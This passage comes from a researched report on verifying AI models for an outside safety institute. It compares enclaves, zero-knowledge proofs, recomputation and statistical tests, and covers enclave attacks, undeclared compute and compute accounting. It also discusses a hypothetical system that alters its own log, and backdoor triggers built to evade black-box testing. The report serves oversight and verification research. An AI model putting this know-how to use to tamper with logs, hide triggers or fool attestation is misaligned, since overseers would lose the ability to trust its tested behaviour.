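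| Prover | Model | Weights | Reported proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per inference |
| Qu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-2 | 117 million | under 25 seconds per inference |
| zkPyTorch (Polyhedra Network), 2025 | Llama-3 | 8 billion | 150 seconds per token, one processor core |
| Gailly and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-2 | 117 million | 174 tokens per minute |
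| Attestable (reported by noze), August 2026 | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 53–77 tokens per second, one H100 GPU |
| FlashProve (reported by Solberg), November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion | 111 tokens per second, one H100 GPU |
| Sable (Solberg), November 2026 | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 41–65 tokens per second, one RTX PRO 6000 GPU |

These figures come from the provers' own developers and differ in hardware, text length and what the proof covers. The 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 is especially hard to interpret because, as noze points out, the preprint describes no experimental set-up. For one image model, Polyhedra Network lists 6.3 seconds per picture, while the preprint lists 2.2, according to noze. Some published times are projections, such as the figure in *NanoZK* (2026) of about 2 minutes for GPT-2 on 12 machines, which is based on tests on much smaller networks. Timings by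 outsiders are rare. One, in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), measured 57.1 tokens per minute on a model with 0.27 billion weights, or 89% of the reported rate.

Attestable's claim deserved some suspicion when it appeared. CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* quotes its chief executive, Yogev Bar-On, as saying that most people had doubted the company could do it. The technical post calls its results "alpha" and says the prover handles at most 16,000 tokens of text and rounds the numbers in matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers. The post doesn't name the proof system, so outsiders can't check the claimed security, and in August they couldn't run the software either. Sable makes the speeds more believable. On a model of nearly the same size and texts of the same length, it runs at roughly 80% of Attestable's rates on a different GPU, and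 Solberg has published the code. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and its proofs are many times larger than the 4 to 8 megabytes Attestable reports.

### What the fast proofs cover

By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's most likely continuation of a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as complete. Such a cut would matter to the institute, because a transcript that stops just before the system alters its log looks like good behaviour. A Sable proof, by contrast, covers every token, the stopping rule and any random sampling.

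But unlike FlashProve, Sable does not hide the weights. Solberg estimates that anyone who collected about 20,000 Sable proofs could work out a secret model's weights. A test of 3,000 tasks with one proof each would produce 15% of that number. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, though Solberg plans to add an outer zero-knowledge layer.

Both systems prove a whole-number version of the model, whereas companies normally run models with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. For FlashProve, the two versions differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of texts. The conversion need not make a model much worse. On two newer models, Solberg's versions stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals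 in tests of knowledge and school mathematics. But 1.7 points is 17 times the institute's whole limit of 0.1%, and nobody has measured how the conversion affects rare rule-breaking. The institute would have to insist that customers get the whole-number version too.

The developer's system also uses tools, and it would alter its log through one of them. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs for language models cover only the model's own computation in a single inference. A dishonest company could invent a tool's output and then give a valid proof of how the model responded to it. To rely on a proved transcript, the institute would need separate evidence of what each tool did.

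Proving a model's output takes far more computation than running the model, but the price is no longer unreasonable. Proving tokens with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg prices a proof of 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving the institute's 3,000 tasks of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $47 and take one GPU about 19 hours. The Nitro prototype would take 19 days and cost $174 for the same number of tokens, with a model a quarter of the size.

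Each successor also needs a new commitment in a form the prover can use. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about training, making this commitment took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights on models with up to 13 billion weights. If the trend continued, a model with 32 billion weights would need a little over an hour, which is acceptable for a system that changes once a week but too slow for one that updates its weights after every task.

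### Anthropic's commitment to provable inference

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, listed two "moonshot" security projects. One was a prototype of provable inference, with a target date in September 2026. On October 19 Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. During the project it had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare, harmless fault.

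The company now calls the project "inference verification" because it says "provable inference" suggests a narrower approach than it needs. It says it wants high assurance that nobody has tampered with its models' outputs. The broader approach makes sense for its own security, since a signature from its own key is enough to show the company that nobody changed a message on the way. An outsider who distrusts the company learns much less from that signature, because whoever holds the key can sign anything.

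FlashProve, released two weeks later, is closer to what the institute needs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Solberg notes that a computer has checked the mathematical proofs of the protocol's security, but the programs that implement it have had only ordinary testing. The published results are for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, so outsiders can't use them to check an answer from Anthropic's Claude.

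### Running the computation again

Recomputation needs no new mathematics. For every answer, the developer logs the prompt, the software version and the random seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. It publishes a commitment to the log. A checker then picks entries at random, runs them again on the committed weights and compares the results. If the checker repeats a fraction *s* of the entries and the developer has falsified *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

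1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

Repeating 1% of the log would thus catch a developer that had falsified 300 entries about 95% of the time.

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt even when the seed is the same. Floating-point numbers are rounded after each step, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and the order in which it combines the parts depends on the chip, the software and how many other customers' requests it is handling at once. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. In models that send each token to a few specialised parts,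 called experts, a tiny difference can also change which experts handle it, as *AViD Workshop 2026* notes.

Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They asked a large model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After they rewrote the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on other requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten software took 42 seconds to do work that the original did in 26.

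That fix works when both sides use the same kind of chip and software. Otherwise the checker has to tolerate small differences without letting a different model through. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *DiFR*. The checker feeds the recorded prompt and answer into its own copy of the model and computes, for each position, the token that this copy would have chosen with the same seed. Because the checker follows the recorded answer instead of generating a new one, an early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. Where the tokens disagree, the checker measures how far the recorded token's score fell below that of the token its copy chose. Rounding produces occasional small gaps, while a different model produces larger and more frequent ones. With 300 tokens of output, a run from a model compressed to 4 bits scored worse than an honest run of the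 original in more than 99.9% of random pairings.

The developer can also store short fingerprints of the model's activations, as in TOPLOC, a method that Solberg describes. A checker with the model then tests whether its own activations are close enough. Both methods take the checker little computation, because a model can process a finished text all at once but has to write a new one token by token. A developer could still cheat a little by choosing between nearly tied tokens as it liked while staying within the tolerance.

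Deciding who runs the check is harder. If the institute holds the weights, this breaks the condition that outsiders have no access to them. The developer could give them to a neutral laboratory, though Trask and colleagues knew of no precedent. The checking machine could instead stand in the developer's own building, after the institute had inspected it, and report only "match" or "no match". The institute would then have to trust its inspection and the locks on the room. The machine could also be an enclave, but then the institute would have to trust the chip maker again.

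Solberg also mentions refereed delegation, in which several parties run the computation and a referee settles disputes. If two parties disagree, the referee can repeatedly halve the disputed stretch to find the first step where their records differ. For a billion steps this takes about 30 rounds, and the referee then repeats only that step. But the method requires honest parties' records to match exactly, and at least one honest party must hold the weights.

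### Comparing samples of answers

A statistical identity test needs neither weights nor help from the developer. The tester sends the same prompts many times to a remote service and to a reference copy of the model, and asks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. Let *X* and *X*′ be two answers from the service to the same prompt, let *Y* and *Y*′ be two from the reference copy, and let *k* count the positions at which two answers have the same token. The statistic estimates

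*D* = E[*k*(*X*, *X*′)] + E[*k*(*Y*, *Y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*X*, *Y*)],

where E stands for the average over many answers. If the service runs the reference model, answers from the two sources match each other as often as answers from one source do, and *D* is zero. A tester can find out how large *D* gets by chance by comparing the reference copy with itself, and raise the alarm only above that level.

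With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test typically detected changes such as compression, fine-tuning and watermarking about three times in four (median power 77.4%). Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. A difference doesn't prove bad faith, since a bug or undisclosed compression would have the same effect.

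With this choice of *k*, *D* depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so the test cannot distinguish models that match on those frequencies but combine the tokens into different sentences. It is also weak against partial substitution. If the service answers a fraction *q* of requests with another model, *D* falls to *q*² times its value for a complete swap. The chance variation in *D* is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so detecting a swap on 10% of requests takes about 100 times as many samples as detecting a complete swap. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found such tests weak against random substitution and against subtle changes such as compression. A service that recognised the test prompts could also send only those to the genuine model.

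A test of this kind can barely detect rare rule-breaking. Suppose last week's system altered its log in 1 task in 1,000, this week's does so in 1 in 300, and the two are otherwise identical. Then *D* is (1/300 − 1/1,000)² times its value for a comparison between ordinary and rule-breaking answers. The tester would need about 180,000 times as many samples as for that comparison, and counting violations directly would take far less work.

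The institute also has no reference answers for a private successor. It could save answers from its own test and compare later ones with them, which might reveal an unannounced change in the middle of the week. But a sensitive test should also flag each planned rewrite, even if the new version behaves better.

### Choosing between the methods

Proofs are now the most serious alternative to the chip for showing that committed weights produced a given answer. They suit the institute best if it has the resources to write new tasks every week and the developer agrees to serve the whole-number model. If the institute wants to reuse secret tasks, it still needs an enclave or a checking machine that it trusts as much. A statistical test can add a low-effort check on the service between audits.

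| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Recomputation | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider must trust | The chip maker and the approved software | The cryptography and the checking software | Whoever runs the check, and a complete log | The reference copy, and that the service treats test prompts like any others |
| Cost | 1–3% slower on well-configured GPUs | About 40 to 95 times the cost of running the model | At most about one extra run of each sampled answer | Repeated queries, about 10 per prompt for large changes |
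| Secrecy of the weights | Hidden from the outsider | Hidden, if the proof is truly zero-knowledge | Exposed to whoever runs the check | Hidden, apart from what answers reveal |
| Secrecy of the test tasks | Hidden from the developer | Exposed to the developer | Exposed if the developer produced the original answers | Exposed to the service |
| Successor with no public copy | Works after a new digest and a new test | Works after a new commitment and new proofs | Works if the checker gets each new version | Shows only that answers have changed since an earlier sample |

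## What must be trusted, and what can go unreported?

If the institute tests the system inside an enclave, whoever holds the chip's signing keys has to be honest, and the enclave has to be as isolated as its maker promises. A zero-knowledge proof would remove both conditions. With either method, the digest has to cover everything that affects the system's behaviour, the program that runs has to match the source code that outsiders reviewed, and the test has to count violations correctly. Even a true score applies only to the copy that was tested, and the developer may be running others.

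### The chip maker's keys

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an enclave as separating the company that runs a chip, such as Microsoft, from the one that secures it, such as Intel, and from whoever controls the data. To stop worrying about the company that runs the chip, the institute has to trust the chip maker instead. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's signing key, or who can certify a new one, can sign a report containing any digest without having the chip. The institute might then receive a report that passes every check for a test that never ran.

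Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept. One safeguard is to require signatures under several makers' keys, so that no single company could forge a report. Another is a physically unclonable function, which derives a chip's key from tiny accidental differences in its manufacture instead of from a number the maker chose and could have copied. Someone would still have to vouch that a given key came from a real chip.

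A protected AI server typically combines an Intel or AMD processor with NVIDIA GPUs, and each maker vouches for its own chips. But the GPU's protection relies on the processor's enclave, so using chips from two makers doesn't automatically divide the trust between them. According to researchers quoted in SecurityWeek, their TEE.fail attack on the processors also broke GPU attestation because of this dependence.

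### Flaws in the isolation

When isolation fails, the machine's operator may be able to read the institute's tasks, alter the test as it runs, or obtain a signed report about software that isn't running. Researchers demonstrated all three in 2025 and 2026. The makers' responses depended largely on whether the attacker needed physical access.

TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access, broke the secrecy of protected memory on the newest Intel and AMD processors in October 2025 and could expose the keys that sign reports. Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked on an older generation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and according to SC Media neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different flaw, which could let an attacker run any code on the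 chip's security processor. AMD also places this flaw outside its threat model, but offers fixes for it.

The makers do generally accept responsibility when a malicious operator can attack without opening the machine. In January, *StackWarp* (2026), from the German information security research centre CISPA, announced a flaw that broke the integrity of programs in AMD's protected virtual machines. AMD rated the flaw as low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches existed. Fabricked, a flaw disclosed in April, gave the operator full access to protected memory and allowed it to forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. AMD had already released new firmware. For TDXRay, which let an operator infer secrets from Intel's enclaves, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves the fix to whoever writes the software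 inside, who can prevent the leak by following Intel's guidance. An institute that writes its own test program would have to do this itself.

The latest cases date from November 2026. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior and Skyfall both expose data in AMD's protected virtual machines. Mior can also alter that data and make the signed report describe harmless software while something else runs. AMD lists a first set of updates dated 12 August, but planned to give server makers further updates only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Kovacs's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026), published the same week, reports more than 200 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD products, some still without fixes. Many were in graphics products, but critical ones affected the software for Intel's TDX enclaves.

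A verifier can protect itself by refusing reports from machines with outdated firmware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, the bulletin on Fabricked, lists the version numbers to require. But this doesn't help with reports the verifier has already accepted. If the institute received a signed score in July from a machine that was vulnerable to Mior, it can't tell in November whether anyone used the flaw. To repeat the test on an updated machine, the institute would need to have recorded the firmware version with every score, and the developer would need to have kept the old weights.

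The exclusion of physical attacks matters most when the developer owns the hardware, because the party that the institute is checking then has physical access to the servers. In a rented cloud, an attacker would need the cloud company's help to open the machine.

### Settings outside the digest

A well-protected chip can still sign a digest that doesn't cover something important. The best public evidence comes from WhatsApp, whose owner, Meta, built a service that runs a language model inside enclaves to summarise users' messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) says that the user's app checks the enclave's digests against a third party's records when it sets up a session. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), one of two outside audits, identifies the third party as Cloudflare, an internet company, and says that its logs include hashes of the model's prompts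 and the enclave's software.

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits for the other audit. Six consultants did the main review in February 2025, with full access to the source code. They found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Trail of Bits described the audit in April 2026 in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

Their main lesson concerned configuration. The enclave read some of its settings (environment variables) after the chip took the digest. A malicious Meta employee could have used them to load unapproved code into the enclave, and users' apps would still have accepted the attestation. The digest also didn't cover the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system, which could have given the operator access to protected memory. Meta added the tables to the digest. It left the settings out, but now allows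 only a fixed set of them, with short values made of harmless characters.

Trail of Bits concludes that an enclave should treat any data outside the digest as potentially hostile. Strict checking works well for a setting with a few legitimate values, but it would not work for the notes that the developer's system writes to itself, because nobody has a filter that can recognise which notes would lead the system to alter its log.

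Other high-severity findings concerned checks that Meta's software omitted. The app accepted reports without a nonce, so an attacker who had compromised an enclave once could have reused its report indefinitely. It also relied on the firmware version stated in the report, which compromised firmware could falsify, instead of the one in AMD's signed certificate. The service did not verify the attestation of the GPUs that ran the language model. Meta fixed all of these before launch.

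Meta resolved 16 issues, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved, and those eight were all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits is a little generous when it writes in its 2026 account that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. The full audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), lists two high-severity issues as only partly resolved. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's software from its source code or confirm where the processors that sign the reports had come from. Meta now publishes a digest of each processor's certificate, which would let people notice a key that is publicly known to be stolen but not one extracted in secret.

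The origin of the processor matters because an attestation identifies software, not a particular machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a connection protected by attestation from a genuine server to a compromised one without the user noticing. The key exchange during attestation is supposed to prevent this, but the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection and none prevented it. WhatsApp's service was among those affected. The institute would therefore do well to keep its own list of approved machines.

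A digest of the weights can also be incomplete. Gloria Z warns that a badly specified hashing scheme could give two very different models the same digest without anyone breaking the hash function. For example, the same six numbers, in the same order, can fill a table with two rows of three or three rows of two. If the program hashes the numbers but not the table's shape, both tables get the same digest, although a model would compute different things with them. Two different models can also share a digest if the program hashes the weights before compressing them and leaves the compression settings out of the digest.

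Even a complete digest taken at start-up doesn't cover what enters the enclave later. *EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues) proposes a second digest that accumulates every outside input in order. The verifier computes the same digest from the inputs it knows about and compares the two, which would reveal any inserted or reordered input. This added 0.47% to the training time of a small language model, though the overhead reached 18% in one test with a tiny image model. The current version requires the verifier to know all the inputs, but in a secret test the institute knows the tasks and not the weights, so the scheme would need adapting.

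### The build and the test program

The chip hashes the compiled program, while reviewers read source code. If the two don't correspond, the institute may have approved one program and received a valid report about another. The best safeguard is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the published source into an identical file and compare digests. Neither WhatsApp's enclave nor the Google pilot had one. A common substitute is a build service such as GitHub Actions, which compiles the program and signs a statement of which source it used, but the institute then has to trust that service.

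Finally, the chip will sign a score whether or not it is correct. Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, or checking how a system responds when its parts misbehave. The institute could run its test on a model deliberately trained to alter its log in, say, 1 task in 100, and see whether the program reports about 1%.

### The copy that nobody declared

Even if everything so far holds and the institute has a true score for this week's version, the software that divides a server into virtual machines can start a second virtual machine with a different model or without any monitoring. The isolation that keeps the test secret also prevents either virtual machine from observing the other. Gloria Z calls the difference between attesting one deployment and monitoring a whole chip a "gaping hole" in the plan.

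A customer who insists on signed replies is fairly safe from this, because an undeclared copy could not produce a report with the tested digest. But the developer's staff might use an untested successor internally, or train the next one on the spare chips. In either case, no customer would see an unsigned reply, and the institute would have nothing to check.

This matters most for proposed international agreements that would limit the training of powerful models. Under such an agreement, companies might declare all the work their chips do. Gloria Z distinguishes three questions: whether the declarations are accurate, whether the declared work follows the rules, and whether the declarations are complete. Attestation can help check accuracy and rule-following, but only for declared work.

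Her example is a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second. If 1% of this capacity goes unreported, the hidden work proceeds at

0.01 × 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations per second.

The hidden work reaches 10^24 operations after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, which she rounds to 100. She calls this total the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose fellowship supported her work. The estimate assumes the chips run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the hidden work would take about 290 days.

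### Accounting for every chip

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a remedy called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, a verifier checks the register, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. With *N* chips of speed *s* over a time *T*, and *V* operations that the verifier has confirmed, the most that could have gone unreported is

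*U* = *NsT* − *V*.

Over a year, the 10,000 GPUs could perform about 3.2 × 10^26 operations. To keep *U* below 10^24, the verifier would have to account for 99.7% of them, or 99.97% with 100,000 GPUs. Idle time also counts towards *U* unless the data centre can prove that the chips were idle. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that it is hard to show that *U* is small enough with most methods of identifying what chips are doing.

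The verifier can catch invented entries in the register by rerunning a random sample of the declared work. But if an operator exaggerated every entry by 1%, the outputs would all be genuine, and the verifier would detect the exaggeration only by measuring how much computation each job needs to within 1%. The checking also has to happen somewhere that leaks neither side's secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Roy Rinberg of Harvard has a prototype that copes with the small differences between repeated runs. Gloria Z notes that researchers have tried enclave-based checking on a small model but not yet on frontier models in production.

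Sensors on power cables and network links could provide evidence that does not depend on the chips' own reports. Training and ordinary use have different patterns of power use and network traffic, and the readings are coarse enough to reveal little about a company's methods. But coarse readings also make it harder to notice that 100 GPUs out of 10,000 are doing something else. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to classify work by power use when the operator is trying to mislead the sensors. It would be easier if the verifier could see the code for a while and learn the power pattern of each kind of work. As of May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* described the research on power signatures as initial.

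Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the network connections themselves. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. A reply of 1,000 tokens is only a few kilobytes and passes easily, but chips that train a model together have to exchange far more. Updating every weight of a model with 100 billion weights, at 2 bytes per update, means sending 200 gigabytes. Scher and Thiergart think such limits need only minor changes to existing technology. But they would not be enough for the threshold in Gloria Z's example. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, a single group of 128 could reach 10^24 operations in about 90 days without sending anything over the slow link. The groups would have to be smaller, or the verifier would need other checks as well.

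A memory challenge tests whether a GPU holds the model that the operator has declared. The verifier asks for a quick calculation that uses a random part of the weights, and a GPU that has to fetch those weights from elsewhere will answer too late. By itself, this shows what is in the memory but not what the processor does between challenges. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND, a research institute, proposed building on such challenges, or on proofs that a chip has erased its memory, to establish what a data centre is doing. The operator might not have to replace or modify its hardware, but the idea is still a research proposal.

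The alternative is to add hardware, such as the security devices proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. These can save snapshots of an AI chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. Their enclosures destroy the chip if they detect tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also thought that the vast majority of the methods in their survey needed years of research before anyone could use them.

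These checks work better together, because an operator who hides some work must then keep the register, the power readings, the network traffic and the memory challenges consistent with one another. They still cover only chips whose location the verifier knows. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because many small sites can increasingly train a model together. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras. A chip's response times to servers around the world could also show where it is, but somebody with a stolen key could fake the responses from another place.

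### Why a state is a harder case

Enclaves were meant mainly for customers who rent a machine and don't fully trust the staff who run it. The likely cheater is an operator who wants to save money or look at data. Locked cages and cameras make physical attacks risky for an individual employee, and a company that cheated would risk losing its other customers.

In a treaty between states, the government under inspection may control the building, the staff and the cameras. It could open the machines before inspectors saw them and take as long as it liked. Chip makers say physical attacks are out of scope, but in this setting those are the most likely kind. A government may also have influence over the chip maker. Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so Chinese inspectors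 who relied on attestation alone would be trusting American firms to vouch for American data centres. Gloria Z thinks that depending only on makers from one country is probably unacceptable.

Participants in the AViD workshop doubted that attestations from inside an adversary's data centre would be enough on their own, and expected physical measurements from outside to be harder to manipulate in some respects. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, even for the narrower task of testing a model in an enclave. They are still fairly optimistic about verification overall, because physical inspection can often replace technology that isn't ready.

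A large AI developer falls somewhere between a cloud company and a state. It may own its data centres and employ excellent engineers, but it can't order a chip maker to hand over keys, and a court can compel it to give outsiders access.

### Building on commercial products

Gloria Z nevertheless argues for starting from services like WhatsApp's. Apple, Google and Tinfoil also have designs for running AI models on private data inside enclaves, and they have a commercial reason to make these work. The user's software already checks an attestation at the start of each session, and an outside auditor could make the same check. The company could add rules to the attested program, such as requiring it to pass every request through a safety filter and record how much computation it used. An auditor would verify that the rules are in force without reading anyone's conversations. She therefore thinks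 society does not have to give up private AI services to prevent misuse.

The WhatsApp audit gives this argument some support. To launch a commercial product, Meta paid for two outside reviews and repaired serious flaws first, though no treaty or regulator required it. But an outsider who distrusts Meta would especially want to see the two remaining high-severity issues fully closed. These were the unreproducible build and the uncertain origin of the processors, and both were left partly open. Gloria Z herself expects companies to gain little from protecting their services against extreme adversaries. A company running a private service also has no commercial need to account for every other chip in the building.

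She objects to relying on enclaves mainly because nobody outside the chip makers can audit the hardware. A finished chip has no equivalent of a reproducible build to show that its circuits match the design, and the design is usually secret anyway. A government could send an auditor into the factory, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra have begun to publish designs for the security components of chips, and some of this work has reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. Gloria Z thinks hardware could follow cryptography and operating systems, where rivals came to share open components because none would trust another's secret ones. An open design would let outsiders look for mistakes and hidden functions, but they would still have to trust the factory to build what the design shows. She thinks most flaws in today's enclaves can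 be fixed, but she sees no settled way to ensure that all of a data centre's computation is reported, or to address hardware makers' power to create and certify the keys.

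## What does an attested score say about untested behaviour?

Suppose every safeguard works. The chip is secure, the digest covers everything that matters, and the institute holds a signed statement that this week's system completed 3,000 tasks without altering its log. The statement is true, but it covers only those 3,000 tasks, and customers will give the system many others that nobody has tested.

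### What 3,000 clean tasks support

The figure of 3,000 comes from the same equation as the earlier result for 500 tasks, (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, where *p* is the chance of a violation in each task and *n* is the number of tasks. Solving it for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*,

because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 the exact answer is 2,995 tasks. A plan that tolerated one violation would need about 4,700.

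The 95% describes the test and not the system. It means that a system over the limit would produce a clean result less than one time in twenty. How likely it is that this particular system is within the limit also depends on how likely that was beforehand. (Repeating the test on every weekly version adds further chances of error, which is a separate problem.)

The calculation also requires independent tasks. If the institute made its 3,000 tasks by rewording 100 templates, and the system treats all versions of a template alike, the institute has in effect run 100 tests. A clean result would then rule out only rates above about 3%.

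Finally, the test tasks have to resemble those in real use. Suppose the system alters its log in 1 of every 20 tasks in which a program crashes, and never otherwise. If programs crash in 1% of the test tasks, the violation rate in the test is 0.05%, half the institute's limit. For a customer whose programs crash in 20% of tasks, the rate is 1%, ten times the limit. The signed score is correct for the test tasks, but nothing in the attestation would reveal the customer's higher rate.

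### A trigger that the test rarely meets

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how far wrong such an inference can go. The model in question has a trigger, an input condition under which it behaves differently from how it behaves elsewhere. For the institute's system, the trigger might be a log that already holds more than 100,000 entries. A test environment would nearly always start with a fresh log, while long-standing customers would have long ones. Four quantities matter:

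- ε is the share of test tasks that contain the trigger.
- δ is the share of tasks in real use that contain it.
- *L* is the gap in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between tasks with the trigger and tasks without it. If a violation counts as 1 and the system always commits one when the trigger is present and never otherwise, *L* is 1.
- *m* is the number of tests, drawn at random from the test tasks.

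The proof compares a safe system with a triggered system that gives exactly the same outputs whenever the trigger is absent. The chance that all *m* tests miss the trigger is (1 − ε)^*m*. When that happens, the tester sees the same results from either system and has to give the same estimate of the risk for both. But the true risks differ by at least δ*L*, so the estimate must be wrong by at least δ*L*/2 for one of them. If a coin toss decided which system the tester received, the estimate would land on the wrong side at least half the time. For at least one of the two systems, therefore,

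expected error ≥ (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*,

however cleverly the tester analyses the results.

A simpler argument doubles this bound. Whatever number the tester gives, its distances from the two true risks add up to at least δ*L*, so the average error when the tests miss the trigger is at least δ*L*/2.

Now take a trigger that appears in 1 test task in 100,000 but in half of all real tasks, with *L* = 1. The triggered system would break the rule in half of its real work. After 10,000 tests, the formula gives

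(0.5 × 1 / 4) × (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.11,

an error of at least 11 percentage points, or 23 with the doubled constant. The tester would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

| Tests | Chance of meeting the trigger | Srivastava's lower bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3% | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.05 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.006 |

Finding this trigger with 95% probability takes about 300,000 tests, by the same rule of three. A hundred chips as fast as the unprotected GPU in Schnabl and colleagues' comparison could run that many 1,000-token tasks in about four hours. Writing 300,000 realistic tasks would be harder, and the institute wouldn't know whether that was enough, because it doesn't know ε. If no test task contains the trigger, ε is zero and more tests of the same kind don't help.

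### How pessimistic the assumptions are

Srivastava chose the two systems to be as hard to tell apart as possible, and says that the bounds do not imply that ordinarily trained models behave like this. The most demanding assumption is that behaviour on other tasks gives no sign of the trigger. One example in Srivastava is a self-driving car that engineers have rarely tested in snow and that a customer drives in a snowy region. A real car that copes badly with snow would probably also do somewhat worse in sleet or heavy rain, which an alert tester could notice and investigate. Srivastava also assumes that harmful output is unmistakable once the trigger appears, but this makes the tester's job easier.

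The theorem applies to a tester who draws tasks at random. A better tester would look at the answers so far and choose the next task accordingly. For such adaptive testing Srivastava proves a much weaker bound,

expected error ≥ (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε).

Here a random function decides which inputs are triggers, so every input has the same chance ε of being one, and earlier answers don't help the tester find one. But triggers are then, on average, as rare in real use as in the test, so δ no longer appears in the formula. With the numbers used above, the bound is about 2 in a million. For any ε, it is at most *L*/(16*m*), which for 3,000 tests is 0.002%, far below the institute's limit of 0.1%. So the adaptive theorem doesn't show that a resourceful tester could miss a serious problem.

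Srivastava restores a large gap using cryptography. The model contains a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. An input has two parts, and the trigger is present when the function maps one part to the other. Somebody with the key can add a valid pair to every real task, which makes δ = 1. A tester without the key would have to guess, and with parts *n* bits long, each guess succeeds with probability 2^−*n*. The proof fails if the tester can compute the function in the easy direction, because the tester could then make valid pairs too.

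This describes sabotage, since somebody has to plant the function and then mark the real tasks. Attestation makes the marking harder. If the attested serving program passes customers' tasks to the model unaltered, with the same standing instructions as in the test, the developer cannot add the secret pair. The developer would have to rely on something that already comes with the tasks, such as the date or the length of the log.

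### Models that recognise tests

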